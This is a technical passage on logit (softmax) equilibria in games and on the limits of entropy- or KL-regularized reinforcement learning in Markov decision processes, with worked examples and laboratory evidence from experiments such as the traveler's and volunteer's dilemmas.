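At any positive temperature player 1 sometimes defects, so punishing lowers the punisher's expected payoff and the punishment probability y is below one half. An equilibrium with y above one half therefore cannot be a limit. If a/β is one half or more, punishment is never likely enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and defection is the only approachable equilibrium.

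Now suppose that a/β is below one half and that some logit equilibria converge to full cooperation, with the punishment probability y converging to a value above a/β. For small enough T, player 1's advantage from cooperating stays above some fixed d > 0, so player 1 defects with probability less than exp(−d/T). Player 2's expected loss from punishing is then at most α exp(−d/T), which goes to zero faster than T, so y approaches one half. The limit of y therefore cannot lie strictly between a/β and one half.

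At a/β itself the argument fails, because player 1's advantage from cooperating also goes to zero. Player 1 can then keep defecting with a probability proportional to T, as is needed for player 2 to punish less than half the time. If a = α = 1 and β = 4, the odds against player 2 punishing must approach three to one, so (1 − x)/T must approach log 3. At T = 0.1, player 1 defects about 8 per cent of the time in this equilibrium and player 2 punishes with probability 0.31. At T = 0.01 the figures are 1 per cent and 0.26.

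To see that these limits occur, take a punishment probability y, find player 1's softmax response to it, and then find player 2's response to that. If y = a/β, player 1 cooperates half the time, and at low T player 2 almost never punishes in response. If y is slightly higher, player 1 almost always cooperates and player 2 punishes with probability close to one half. If y is one half, player 2 punishes with probability just below one half. Player 2's response therefore equals y at a point just above a/β and at another just below one half. It also equals y at a point near zero, where player 1 defects. Each of these three points is a logit equilibrium.

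So three equilibria are approachable: defection without punishment, cooperation with punishment probability one half, and cooperation with punishment probability a/β. The two cooperative equilibria describe behaviour at very different temperatures. At T = 0.1, player 1 defects about once in 22,000 choices in the logit equilibrium near one half, and once in 12 or 13 in the one near a/β.

### Weakly dominated actions in the limit

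Punishing is weakly dominated by not punishing: it is never better and sometimes worse. Game theorists often dismiss equilibria that use such actions, for example by requiring Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection. As Velez and Brown (2018) state it in *Empirical equilibrium*, an equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of profiles in which players take every action with positive probability, but the probability of any action that is not a best response goes to zero. In the punishment game, player 1 defects with positive probability in every such profile, so punishing is not a best response and its probability must go to zero. Defection without punishment is therefore the only perfect equilibrium.

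Perfection requires inferior actions to become rare, however small the payoff loss from taking them. Under softmax choice, they need not become rare if that loss vanishes as quickly as it does here. Velez and Brown note that McKelvey and Palfrey had already given examples of limits in which players take weakly dominated actions with positive probability. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium therefore does not guarantee convergence to a perfect one.

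Velez and Brown define an empirical equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium that is the limit of play in which nobody takes one action more often than another unless it earns more. In such play player 2 never punishes more than half the time, so no noise of this kind, logit or otherwise, can lead to the cooperative equilibria with y above one half. The cooperative equilibria with y between a/β and one half are all empirical equilibria, and Velez and Brown prove that some sequence of smooth noisy choice rules leads to each of them as the players become exact maximisers.

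In the punishment game, giving the players different temperatures is enough to fill the gap between a/β and one half. With a = α = 1 and β = 4, player 2 punishes with probability 0.4 when player 1's temperature is 0.1 and player 2's is about 0.0061. To keep that probability fixed as player 1's temperature falls to 0.05, player 2's has to fall to about 0.000015. Such precise coordination between two noise levels is hard to imagine in practice, but the example shows that the gap comes from giving both players the same T.

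Perfect equilibria can also be unapproachable. Velez and Brown analyse a symmetric three-action game based on one by Roger Myerson. In one version, the row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | −100,007 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Action 3 | −100,007 | −7 | −7 |

Both players taking action 2 is a perfect equilibrium. Against action 2, action 1 earns just as much, but it is disastrous if the opponent takes action 3 by mistake. Near this equilibrium, action 3 earns a softmax player about 7 less than action 2, so its probability is about exp(−7/T). As T goes to zero, even 100,000 times that probability becomes negligible relative to T. Players then take action 1 at least about as often as action 2, so their play cannot converge to action 2.

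At higher temperatures the danger is large enough to affect play. At T = 1, a player takes action 3 by mistake about once in 1,100 choices, which makes the expected loss from action 1 about 91. At this temperature there is a logit equilibrium in which both players take action 2 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A similar equilibrium exists at T = 0.8 but not at T = 0.7. An equilibrium can therefore describe play at a moderate temperature very well even if no logit equilibria approach it in the limit.

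### Cooperation that rises and then collapses

In the punishment game, too, behaviour at moderate temperatures can differ greatly from the limit. The table shows the logit equilibria and the precision, 1/T, along the path from uniform play, with a = α = 1 and two sizes of fine.

| T | Precision | Cooperates (β = 4) | Punishes (β = 4) | Cooperates (β = 5) | Punishes (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
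| 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a fine of 4, cooperation rises to a peak of about 70 per cent near T = 0.57 as T falls, then collapses. At high temperatures, player 2 punishes almost half the time, more than the one quarter needed to make cooperation player 1's better choice, so player 1 cooperates more often than not. As T falls, player 1 cooperates more, but still defects often enough that punishing lowers player 2's expected payoff, and player 2 responds more strongly to that loss. At about T = 0.45, the punishment probability drops below one quarter and defection becomes player 1's better choice. As player 1 defects more, player 2's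 expected loss from punishing grows.

With a fine of 5, player 1 moves to cooperation quickly enough to prevent this. The punishment probability dips to about 0.44, then rises back towards one half as defections become too rare to affect the choice to punish. The limit is cooperation with punishment probability one half, although that equilibrium is not perfect.

Zhang reports the same peak of 70 per cent at precisions between 6 and 8, with payoffs divided by β, which is 4 here. With the original payoffs, the equivalent precisions are between 1.5 and 2, or temperatures between 0.5 and 0.67.

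A fine of 4 is close to the boundary between the two outcomes. Zhang applies the straight-line approximation from the coordination game and finds that the path leads to cooperation when

2β > 4a + α + √(8aα + α²).

For a = α = 1 this gives a boundary of exactly 4. Solving the logit conditions numerically gives about 4.12, which is why β = 4 ends in defection. Raising player 2's cost of punishing, α, raises the fine required. When α is much larger than a, the condition is roughly β > α + 4a, so the fine has to exceed the cost of punishing by only a small fraction of that cost.

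A much smaller fine is enough to raise cooperation above one half at some temperature. At high T, player 2 punishes about half the time, so player 1 cooperates slightly more than half the time whenever the fine β is above 2a. For fines between 2a and the boundary, people with moderate noise may cooperate more than half the time even though the path ends in defection as T goes to zero.

Zhang compares these results with experiments in which groups of people contribute to a common pool and can fine each other. In a 2008 study, Nikiforakis and Normann varied the ratio of the fine to its cost from 0 to 4. Contributions rose with the ratio, but were high only at ratios of 3 and 4. Cooperation in the softmax model also rises with the ratio, but the amounts don't match the experiment very closely. At a ratio of 3, with a = α = 1, cooperation on the path never exceeds about 55 per cent. Zhang acknowledges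 that moving from a group to two players may also remove something essential.

As in Ann and Bob's game, other logit equilibria lie off the path. With β = 4, two appear below about T = 0.31. As T falls to zero, they approach the cooperative equilibria with punishment probabilities of one half and one quarter, so players who already cooperate could keep cooperating.

### The same pattern in a minority game

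In a minority game, an odd number of players each choose one of two options and want to pick the less crowded one, like drivers choosing between two roads. In *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, Kets and Voorneveld (2007) work out which Nash equilibria are approachable with three players.

Suppose player 1 takes road A and player 2 takes road B. Whichever road player 3 takes, it will have two drivers on it, so player 3 is indifferent. Players 1 and 2 have no reason to switch, because switching could put all three drivers on the same road. Player 3 can therefore mix the two roads in any proportion, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Apart from versions of these equilibria with the players' roles swapped, the only other equilibrium has all three choosing at random.

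We scale the payoffs so that being alone on a road is worth 1 more than sharing it with both other players. A player's advantage from road A is then 1 minus the sum of the other two players' probabilities of taking it. If player 3 takes road A with probability r, strictly between 0 and 1, player 1 gains 1 − r by staying on A and player 2 gains r by staying on B. At low T, both therefore take the other road with exponentially small probability. Player 3's advantage from either road is the difference between these two probabilities. This difference vanishes faster than T, so player 3's probability of taking road A tends to one half.

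This argument doesn't cover r = 0 or r = 1, where players 1 and 2 are no longer both strictly better off staying put. Kets and Voorneveld show that these pure equilibria are also approachable, and so is the one in which everybody chooses at random. So the only approachable equilibria in the continuum are those in which player 3 takes road A always, never or exactly half the time.

As T falls, softmax play approaches the pure equilibria much more slowly than the equilibrium in which player 3 mixes evenly. At T = 0.1, when player 3 mixes evenly, players 1 and 2 each keep to their own road more than 99 per cent of the time. In the logit equilibrium near a pure equilibrium, the two players who share a road each take it only about 84 per cent of the time, and even at T = 0.01 that figure is less than 97 per cent. These two players are almost indifferent between the roads, because at the pure equilibrium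 each would do equally well by joining the driver who is alone. Each has a reason to stay only because their partner sometimes errs and leaves the shared road.

Kets and Voorneveld also study the replicator dynamic, a model in which actions that earn more than average spread through a population. Under this dynamic, the equilibria with at most one player mixing form a single connected set that is stable as a whole. Small disturbances can move player 3's probability along this set, and the dynamic does not return it to one half, so the special role of one half comes from softmax choice.

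### Equilibria of slightly different games

An equilibrium that softmax players never approach in one game may be close to what they do in a very similar game. Solan and Solan (2019) prove a general version of this in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, for games with a fixed number of players and actions. For any margin of error, there is a temperature below which every pair consisting of a game and one of its Nash equilibria lies within that margin of a pair consisting of a game and one of its logit equilibria, and vice versa. The same temperature works for all these games. Because the payoffs may shift slightly as well as the probabilities, the theorem is consistent with a fixed game having equilibria that softmax players never approach.

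The proof builds on a construction by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, which adds each action's expected payoff to the probability that the player takes it. In a Nash equilibrium, these sums determine both the payoffs and the probabilities. All actions in use share the highest payoff, so one can find that payoff by choosing the level at which the amounts of the sums above it total 1. Those amounts are the probabilities, and the rest of each sum is the action's payoff. In a logit equilibrium, the sums also split in exactly one way into payoffs and the softmax probabilities that go with them. Solan and Solan show that the logit split converges to the Nash split as T goes to zero, at a rate that does not depend on the values of the sums.

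In the punishment game with β = 4, softmax players can sustain the cooperative Nash equilibrium with punishment probability 0.8 if player 2 receives a bonus of T log 4, or about 1.386T, for choosing to punish. Player 1 then almost never defects, so the payoffs of player 2's options differ almost entirely by the bonus, which gives odds of four to one in favour of punishing. As T falls, the bonus shrinks, from 0.139 at T = 0.1 to 0.0139 at T = 0.01, and the altered game approaches the original. But removing the bonus always returns the punishment probability to about one half.

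The bonus has to shrink along with T. A fixed bonus for punishing, however small, pushes the probability that player 2 punishes to 1 as T goes to 0. With a bonus of 0.1, that probability is about 0.73 at T = 0.1 and above 0.9999 at T = 0.01. We cannot tell which cooperative equilibrium low-temperature players would be near unless we know the payoffs to a precision finer than T.

A small fixed reduction in the payoff from punishing has a more drastic effect on the limit. Let β = 5, where the path from uniform play leads to cooperation, and suppose that punishing lowers player 2's payoff by an extra 0.01 even if player 1 cooperates. Punishing is now strictly worse than not punishing, so defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only possible limit. But at T = 0.05, a logit equilibrium still exists in which player 2 punishes about 45 per cent of the time and player 1 almost always cooperates.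 Such cooperative equilibria exist until T falls to about 0.008.

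## Laboratory games: behaviour at the noise people show

Economists estimate the temperature T by having people play a game repeatedly and finding the value at which the logit equilibrium makes their choices most likely. The estimates are well above zero. At these temperatures, the Nash equilibrium still describes play fairly well in some games, but in others it mispredicts where most choices fall, or whether an outcome becomes more or less common as the game changes.

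### The traveler's dilemma

Two travellers separately claim compensation for identical lost items, and each receives the lower claim. If the claims differ, the traveller who claimed less also gets a bonus R, and the other pays a penalty R. At any pair of claims above the minimum, at least one traveller can gain by slightly undercutting the other. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to claim the minimum, however small R is (though R must exceed 1 if claims have to be whole numbers).

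In 1999, Monica Capra and colleagues ran the traveler's dilemma with claims between 80 and 200 cents and penalties from 5 to 80 cents. People played repeatedly with changing partners. In later rounds, average claims were above 180 cents at penalties of 5 and 10 cents, and within about 5 cents of the minimum at penalties of 50 and 80. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014) likewise reports that claims are far from the Nash prediction when the penalty is low and converge to it when the penalty is high. Capra and colleagues estimated a single temperature of about 8 cents for all penalties.

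A short calculation shows why the penalty matters to softmax players. Suppose that claims can include fractions of a cent, and let F(x) be the probability that the other player claims less than x, with density f(x). Raising a claim slightly above x earns the extra amount if the other player's claim is higher, which has probability 1 − F(x). It costs 2R if it overtakes the other player's claim, because the player loses the bonus and pays the penalty. The expected payoff therefore changes at the rate 1 − F(x) − 2R f(x), and the logit equilibrium satisfies

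f′(x) = f(x) [1 − F(x) − 2R f(x)] / T.

A larger R makes it more costly to claim more than the other player, which lowers claims. Solving the equation at T = 8 gives these averages.

| Penalty (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim in logit equilibrium (cents) | 183 | 175 | 148 | 132 | 94 | 87 |
| Nash equilibrium claim (cents) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

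Anderson, in *The logit equilibrium*, explains the contrast by noting that Nash equilibrium depends only on the signs of payoff differences, while softmax choice also depends on their sizes. When R is small, claiming too much costs little, so people often do it. That makes high claims a better reply for others, and a little individual noise can "snowball" into a large change in everyone's behaviour.

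As T goes to zero the average claim does fall to 80, but at a penalty of 5 cents it falls extremely slowly.

| T (cents) | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim at a penalty of 5 cents | 183 | 183 | 163 | 141 | 118 | 95 |

At low T, the claims players commonly make must have almost the same expected payoff, so 1 − F(x) is close to 2R f(x). Claims are therefore roughly exponentially distributed, with an average 2R above the floor of the distribution. This floor is about 2R log(1 + 2R/T) below the maximum claim, so with a penalty of R = 5 cents, each tenfold reduction in T lowers the average claim by only about 23 cents. At this penalty, the Nash equilibrium approximates the average claim well only at temperatures below a ten-thousandth of a cent. (Restricting claims to whole cents changes the figures at very low T.) With a penalty of 80 cents,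 the Nash equilibrium is within 7 cents of the average claim even at the temperature that matches people's behaviour.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, each of N people gets a benefit V if at least one of them volunteers, and volunteering costs C, which is less than V. Suppose that everyone volunteers with probability p. Volunteering makes a difference only if none of the other N − 1 people volunteers, so it earns V(1 − p)^(N−1) − C more than not volunteering. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium people are indifferent, which gives

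1 − p = (C/V)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)^N, or

(C/V)^(N/(N−1)).

The probability that nobody volunteers rises with group size N towards C/V, because each person becomes less likely to volunteer, by enough to outweigh the larger number of potential volunteers.

For softmax players, by contrast, at any fixed positive T the probability that nobody volunteers goes to zero as the group grows. Volunteering lowers a player's expected payoff by at most C, so each player volunteers with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(C/T)), a bound that does not depend on N.

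In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested these predictions in the laboratory. They kept C/V at one quarter and varied group size. They found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as both theories predict, but outcomes without a volunteer became steadily rarer as groups grew from 3 to 12 people.

Goeree, Holt and Smith estimated a precision of 11.0, or a temperature of about 0.09, with V = 0.8 and C = 0.2. A separate Bayesian analysis of the data, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, gives 11.1, even with a prior centred on 5. The table uses the volunteer rates predicted by the Bayesian analysis.

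| Group size | Volunteer rate, Nash | Nobody volunteers, Nash | Volunteer rate, T = 0.09 | Nobody volunteers, T = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Noise moves the volunteer rate towards one half. In groups larger than three, this raises the rate above the Nash equilibrium level, and in the largest groups the small increase per person adds up to a large effect.

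The order of the two limits matters. If T goes to zero first and N then goes to infinity, the probability that nobody volunteers approaches C/V, which is 25 per cent in this experiment. If N goes to infinity first, that probability approaches zero and stays there when T is then lowered.

T can also fall as N grows. In a large group, the equilibrium volunteer rate is roughly a constant divided by N, unless T is too high. Softmax players volunteer that rarely only if the expected payoff from volunteering is about T log N lower than from not volunteering. If T equals θC/log N for some fixed θ between 0 and 1, this difference approaches θC, and the probability that nobody volunteers approaches (1 − θ)C/V. The limit can therefore take any value between 0 and C/V, depending on how T and N change. A temperature low enough to give nearly the Nash value in a small group may be much too high in a large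 one. At T = 0.01, about a ninth of the estimated temperature, the probability that nobody volunteers is 20 per cent in a group of twelve, against a Nash value of 22 per cent, but only 9 per cent in a group of a million, against a Nash value of 25 per cent.

A single temperature does not account for everything people did. Goeree, Holt and Smith found that volunteer rates differed more between individuals than the model predicts. They tried adding individual differences to the model, in how much people enjoy volunteering or dislike volunteering when someone else has too. Kopányi-Peuker (2019) had people play once, in groups of 3 to about 100, and found that individual volunteering did not change in a single direction as group size increased, whereas both the symmetric Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium with a fixed T predict that it always falls.

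### Effort games

In a simple version of the minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort, and their payoff is the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own, with c between 0 and 1. Every outcome in which all players choose the same effort is a Nash equilibrium. A player who alone raises their effort is worse off because the minimum stays the same, and one who alone lowers it reduces the minimum by more than they save.

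If efforts can take any value in a range, the logit equilibrium picks out one of this continuum in the limit. Extra effort pays off only if all n − 1 other players choose more, so

T f′(x) = f(x) [(1 − F(x))^(n−1) − c].

Integrating both sides from the lowest possible effort to the highest gives

T [f(highest) − f(lowest)] = 1/n − c.

Because the right-hand side does not depend on T, the difference between the two densities grows without bound as T goes to zero, unless c is 1/n. Play concentrates on the highest effort if c is below 1/n and on the lowest if c is above it. With two players and c = 1/2, the distribution is symmetric and narrows around the middle.

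John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran such games in 1990 with efforts from 1 to 7. When effort was costly (c = 1/2), groups of 14 to 16 people ended up at an effort of 1. When effort was free, 96 per cent of people chose 7 by the last round. In pairs with costly effort and a new partner each round, the median effort was 5. The logit limits for these three cases are 1, 7 and 4. *Limiting LQRE as a Model of Limiting Outcomes* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2008) reports that Anderson, Goeree and Holt took this close match as strong evidence for using the logit limit to predict where learning ends.

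The match is less close for pairs than the medians suggest, because choices were still widely spread and the most common one was 7. Some spread is expected at a positive temperature. In the two-player game, the equilibrium at low T is approximately a bell-shaped distribution around 4 with a standard deviation of 3.6T, where T is in units of the payoff from raising the minimum by one. A standard deviation below half an effort level therefore requires T below about 0.14. But a distribution centred on 4 does not explain why 7 was the most common choice. Yi notes that when the same two people stayed together, 90 per cent reached 7. The logit equilibrium of a single round is the same for changing and fixed pairs, so it cannot explain the difference.

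Median-effort games are a harder test. In experiments that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1991, people in groups of nine earned more when the group's median effort was higher, and less if their own effort differed from the median. In one version, the loss grew with the square of the difference, and three of six groups settled on an effort of 4 and the other three on 5, close to where each had started. In another version, anyone who missed the median earned nothing, and two of three groups settled on 7 and the third on 5.

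Yi showed that when efforts are continuous and losses quadratic, the limit is the highest effort, whether payoffs depend on the median, the minimum or any other rank in the group. The loss from a small deviation is then negligible, because it grows with the square of the distance, while the gain from raising the group's effort is proportional to the distance. With only seven effort levels, the smallest possible deviation is a whole level, and the loss is no longer negligible. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that this moves the limit in the quadratic version from 7 to 4. Every common effort is a Nash equilibrium in both the continuous and the seven-level game, so one cannot predict the change from the set of Nash equilibria.

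Costa-Gomes and colleagues also considered players who believe that the others' efforts move together, and so treat a large group like a single partner. The table compares the two kinds of belief, using the seven effort levels available to participants in the experiment.

| Game | Where people ended up | Logit limit, independent efforts | Logit limit, correlated efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, large groups, costly effort | 1 | 1 | 4 |
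| Minimum, large groups, free effort | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Minimum, changing pairs, costly effort | Median 5, most common choice 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Median, quadratic loss | 4 or 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median, nothing for missing it | Mostly 7 | 4 | 7 |

The assumption of independent beliefs fails in the last game, and the assumption of correlated beliefs fails in the first. Costa-Gomes and colleagues attribute the poor fit to history. Groups that start at different effort levels tend to stay apart, but the logit limit gives one prediction for each game regardless of where a group starts.

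A later experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Frederick Rankin came closer to Yi's continuous setting, with 100 effort levels and quadratic losses. In some treatments the second-lowest effort determined the group's payoff. Groups of five and seven raised their efforts considerably over 21 rounds but stopped well short of the maximum. The logit limit correctly predicts the direction of this change but overstates its size.

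### Whether a good fit is evidence

A model with an adjustable temperature will usually fit better than one without. This flexibility can be a much bigger problem if researchers may also choose the distribution of the payoff disturbances, which logit assumes are independent and extreme-value distributed. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that with a free choice of disturbances, a quantal response model can reproduce any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability. This remains true if the disturbances must have zero mean and be either independent but differently distributed, or identically distributed but not independent.

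Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example in which a single decision-maker chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. The disturbance to the better option is always zero. The disturbance to the worse option is 2 with probability 0.99 and −198 otherwise, so it also averages zero. The decision-maker chooses the worse option 99 per cent of the time.

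They reply by restricting how people respond to payoffs. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has positive probability, small changes in payoffs have small effects, an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. Independent and identically distributed disturbances guarantee these properties if their distribution is the same in every game. In the volunteer's dilemma with twelve people, these properties confine the symmetric equilibrium to volunteer rates between 12 and 50 per cent. Data outside that range would count against the whole class of models, including logit.

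Such restrictions rule out more in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, logit play can produce any cooperation rate below one half, depending on the temperature. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player, one of which logit play almost never uses at moderate and low temperatures. As T varies, the equilibrium passes through nearly every split between the other two in which the better action is more common. Because the model can fit so many outcomes in these two games, a close fit in either is weak evidence for it.

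A stronger test uses one temperature for several games, as Goeree and colleagues do with two experiments by Russell Cooper and others. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated in 20 to 25 per cent of the later rounds, and the logit equilibrium at T = 2.5 gives 22 per cent. In the game of insisting and giving way, people gave way 37 per cent of the time. The symmetric Nash equilibrium gives 25 per cent, and the logit equilibrium at the same temperature gives 39 per cent.

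Haile and colleagues count the traveler's dilemma experiment as a success for a single noise distribution, but they also cite an auction study that formally rejected one and a comparison across several games in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly. The noise that fits best seems to depend on the size of the payoffs, so an estimate of T from one game may not predict behaviour well in another, even if the same people play both.

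### Whether people get colder with practice

McKelvey and Palfrey expected people to estimate payoffs more accurately as they gained experience, which would lower T. Haile and colleagues note that the best-fitting noise does change when studies estimate it separately for different stages of an experiment. If T kept falling, the zero-temperature limit would describe experienced players, however noisy they were at first.

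*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* argues that learning can stop at a positive temperature T, even in games with a single equilibrium. Its author, Olivier Compte, starts from uniform play and lowers T in small steps. At each step, the players repeatedly make softmax responses to each other's latest choice probabilities. If play settles down, they can keep learning and T falls again. If play starts cycling, the payoffs keep changing, so past experience no longer helps players estimate them more accurately, and T stays where it is.

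Undercutting games are prone to such cycles. As T falls, players move to lower claims. Once low claims are common, all high claims earn roughly the same, so softmax players spread their remaining choices widely over them. Those high claims make it worthwhile for others to claim more again.

The table gives the temperatures at which this happens in the traveler's dilemma with whole-number claims from 80 to 200.

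| Penalty | Temperature at which learning stalls |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 8.3 |
| 80 | 25 |

At a penalty of 20, play becomes stable again below about T = 2.4, but gradual learners never reach this stable range. At a penalty of 80, play is unstable only between about T = 25 and T = 14, and small random slips in carrying out a choice are enough to remove the instability. Players can then continue to the minimum claim. This agrees with the laboratory results at high penalties, where Compte's version without slips predicts claims that are too high. At low penalties, that version predicts average claims broadly consistent with the data, without fitting a temperature to them.

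The approach also avoids a problem with payoff units. If an experimenter multiplies all payoffs by ten, a fixed T implies that people will make far fewer errors. In Compte's process, the stalling temperature also rises tenfold, so predicted behaviour stays the same. Compte cites experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber in which the scale of payoffs had little effect on behaviour.

The centipede game gives more mixed support. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass it to the other. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes it at once, but fewer than 10 per cent of people do so in typical experiments. Compte's process stalls with stopping times spread about as widely as in the data, though later on average. Given how others played, people in the experiments would have earned more by waiting longer, and Compte suggests that experience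 might move them towards the prediction. Logit equilibria at lower temperatures have earlier stopping times, but their spread is too narrow.

The volunteer's dilemma poses a problem for this account. If everyone's volunteer rate rises slightly above the logit equilibrium at T = 0.09, the next softmax response falls below it by 1.7 to 2.2 times as much, depending on which of the five group sizes is used. The response after that rises above it by even more, so play moves away from the equilibrium. In groups of twelve, this instability appears once T falls below about 0.12. People in the experiment were therefore more precise than Compte's process allows, if the estimated temperature is taken at face value.

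Compte acknowledges that the result depends on how fast people adapt. Players who move only part of the way towards their new response are less likely to overshoot, and can reach lower temperatures before play becomes unstable. Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, use repeated responses to separate stable logit equilibria from unstable ones, and find that the stable ones predict behaviour better in certain games. The lowest temperature people can reach thus depends on how they revise their choices as well as on the payoffs, and we cannot tell from an estimated T alone whether further practice would lower it.

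## A small decision process: which optimal policy regularised learning approaches

When an agent acts alone, the value of its present choice depends on its own later choices but not on opponents' errors. If it makes softmax choices at every step, lowering T changes both the values of its actions and how sharply it responds to them. In games, this can leave several possible limits, but for a single agent in a finite problem there is only one.

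### The soft Bellman equation

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward k steps later counts γ^k times as much, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

For an exact maximiser, the value of a state is the highest value of any action available there, and the value of an action is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. The soft Bellman equation uses the soft maximum instead. With an entropy bonus, as opposed to the KL penalty used in fine-tuning language models, the weights from the reference policy drop out of the formula given earlier:

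Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T).

The soft-optimal policy takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T). Applying the equations repeatedly from any initial guess for V converges to a solution, because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. The same bound implies that the solution is unique.

Suppose that two first moves, left and right, earn the same reward. Left leads to a state with one action and right to a state with two. All three actions earn the same reward, and the process then ends. An exact maximiser is indifferent between left and right. For the soft-optimal agent with an entropy bonus, the state on the right is worth T log 2 more, because the agent can choose between its two actions at random without losing reward. Discounted to the first move, this advantage is γT log 2. Softmax divides it by T, so the odds are 2^γ to 1 in favour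 of right, or about 1.87 to 1 if γ = 0.9. These odds are the same at every positive temperature, so they also hold in the zero-temperature limit.

If the extra choice instead recurs at every later step, the state on the right is worth T log 2/(1 − γ) more, and the odds of moving right become 2^(γ/(1 − γ)) to 1. These odds are 512 to 1 with γ = 0.9 and about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1 with γ = 0.99, although both moves are still equally good for an exact maximiser.

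*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the policy at low T as approximately uniform over the best actions. This is correct if the values are fixed, but here the difference between them shrinks in proportion to T, so the odds never become even. If every state has a unique best action, the limiting policy is deterministic, as *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) notes.

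### What the limit selects

A short argument gives the general rule. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and D(π) its expected total KL divergence from the reference policy, both discounted. The soft-optimal policy π_T maximises R − T D, so it does at least as well on this measure as any policy π* that is optimal for an exact maximiser. Rearranging gives

0 ≤ R(π*) − R(π_T) ≤ T [D(π*) − D(π_T)].

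The reward that π_T gives up therefore goes to zero with T, provided that some optimal policy has a finite divergence. The divergence of π_T also never exceeds that of any optimal policy, so any limit must be an optimal policy with the smallest divergence among optimal policies. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that in finite problems only one set of visit frequencies for states and actions meets this condition, because the divergence is a strictly convex function of those frequencies.

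With an entropy bonus, the limiting policy has the highest total discounted entropy among the optimal policies. In the example, the agent makes its first move almost deterministically so that it can randomise more later.

With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the agent instead chooses left and right equally often, because a single forced action and an even choice between two actions both match the reference policy exactly. If the state on the left also has two actions but only one is good, the agent must depart from the reference policy there, and in the limit the odds are again 512 to 1. The uniform KL penalty thus favours states where a larger share of the actions are good, whereas the entropy bonus favours states with more good actions.

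All optimal policies have the same expected reward, but they can differ in other ways that matter. In one of Jhaveri and colleagues' examples, one action earns 2 for certain and another earns 4 or nothing with equal probability. Both actions are optimal, so the agent's risk depends on which optimal policy the limit selects.

Some learning methods make the same selection without a penalty. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, study an idealised form of the natural policy gradient, a common training method. This form changes each action's log-probability at a rate equal to its advantage, which is how much more the action earns than the current policy does on average. They prove that if training starts from π₀, the policy after time t is exactly the soft-optimal policy at T = 1/t with π₀ as the reference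 policy. Training for longer is therefore equivalent to lowering the temperature, and training converges to the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from π₀. The proof assumes continuous updates, a separate probability for every action in every state, and a positive chance of visiting each state. A large neural network trained in discrete steps does not meet these conditions.

### Valuing and acting at different temperatures

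To remove the preference for future randomness, Jhaveri and colleagues compute the values from the soft Bellman equation at a temperature σ lower than the temperature T at which the agent acts. The odds in the recurring-choice example are then 512^(σ/T) to 1. With σ = T², they are 1.87 to 1 at T = 0.1 and 1.06 to 1 at T = 0.01. They prove that whenever σ/T goes to zero, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions. The proof requires the reference policy to give the best actions at least some fixed probability in every state. Setting σ to zero gives softmax over optimal values, weighted by the reference policy.

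The difference matters if a designer uses the reference policy to discourage an action without forbidding it. Suppose the reference policy takes an unwanted action only 1 per cent of the time, but always acts optimally afterwards. After the alternative, it chooses between two equally likely actions at each step, only one of which is good. If both first moves are optimal and γ = 0.9, the ordinary soft-optimal policy takes the unwanted action about 84 per cent of the time in the limit. With separate temperatures, that figure is 1 per cent.

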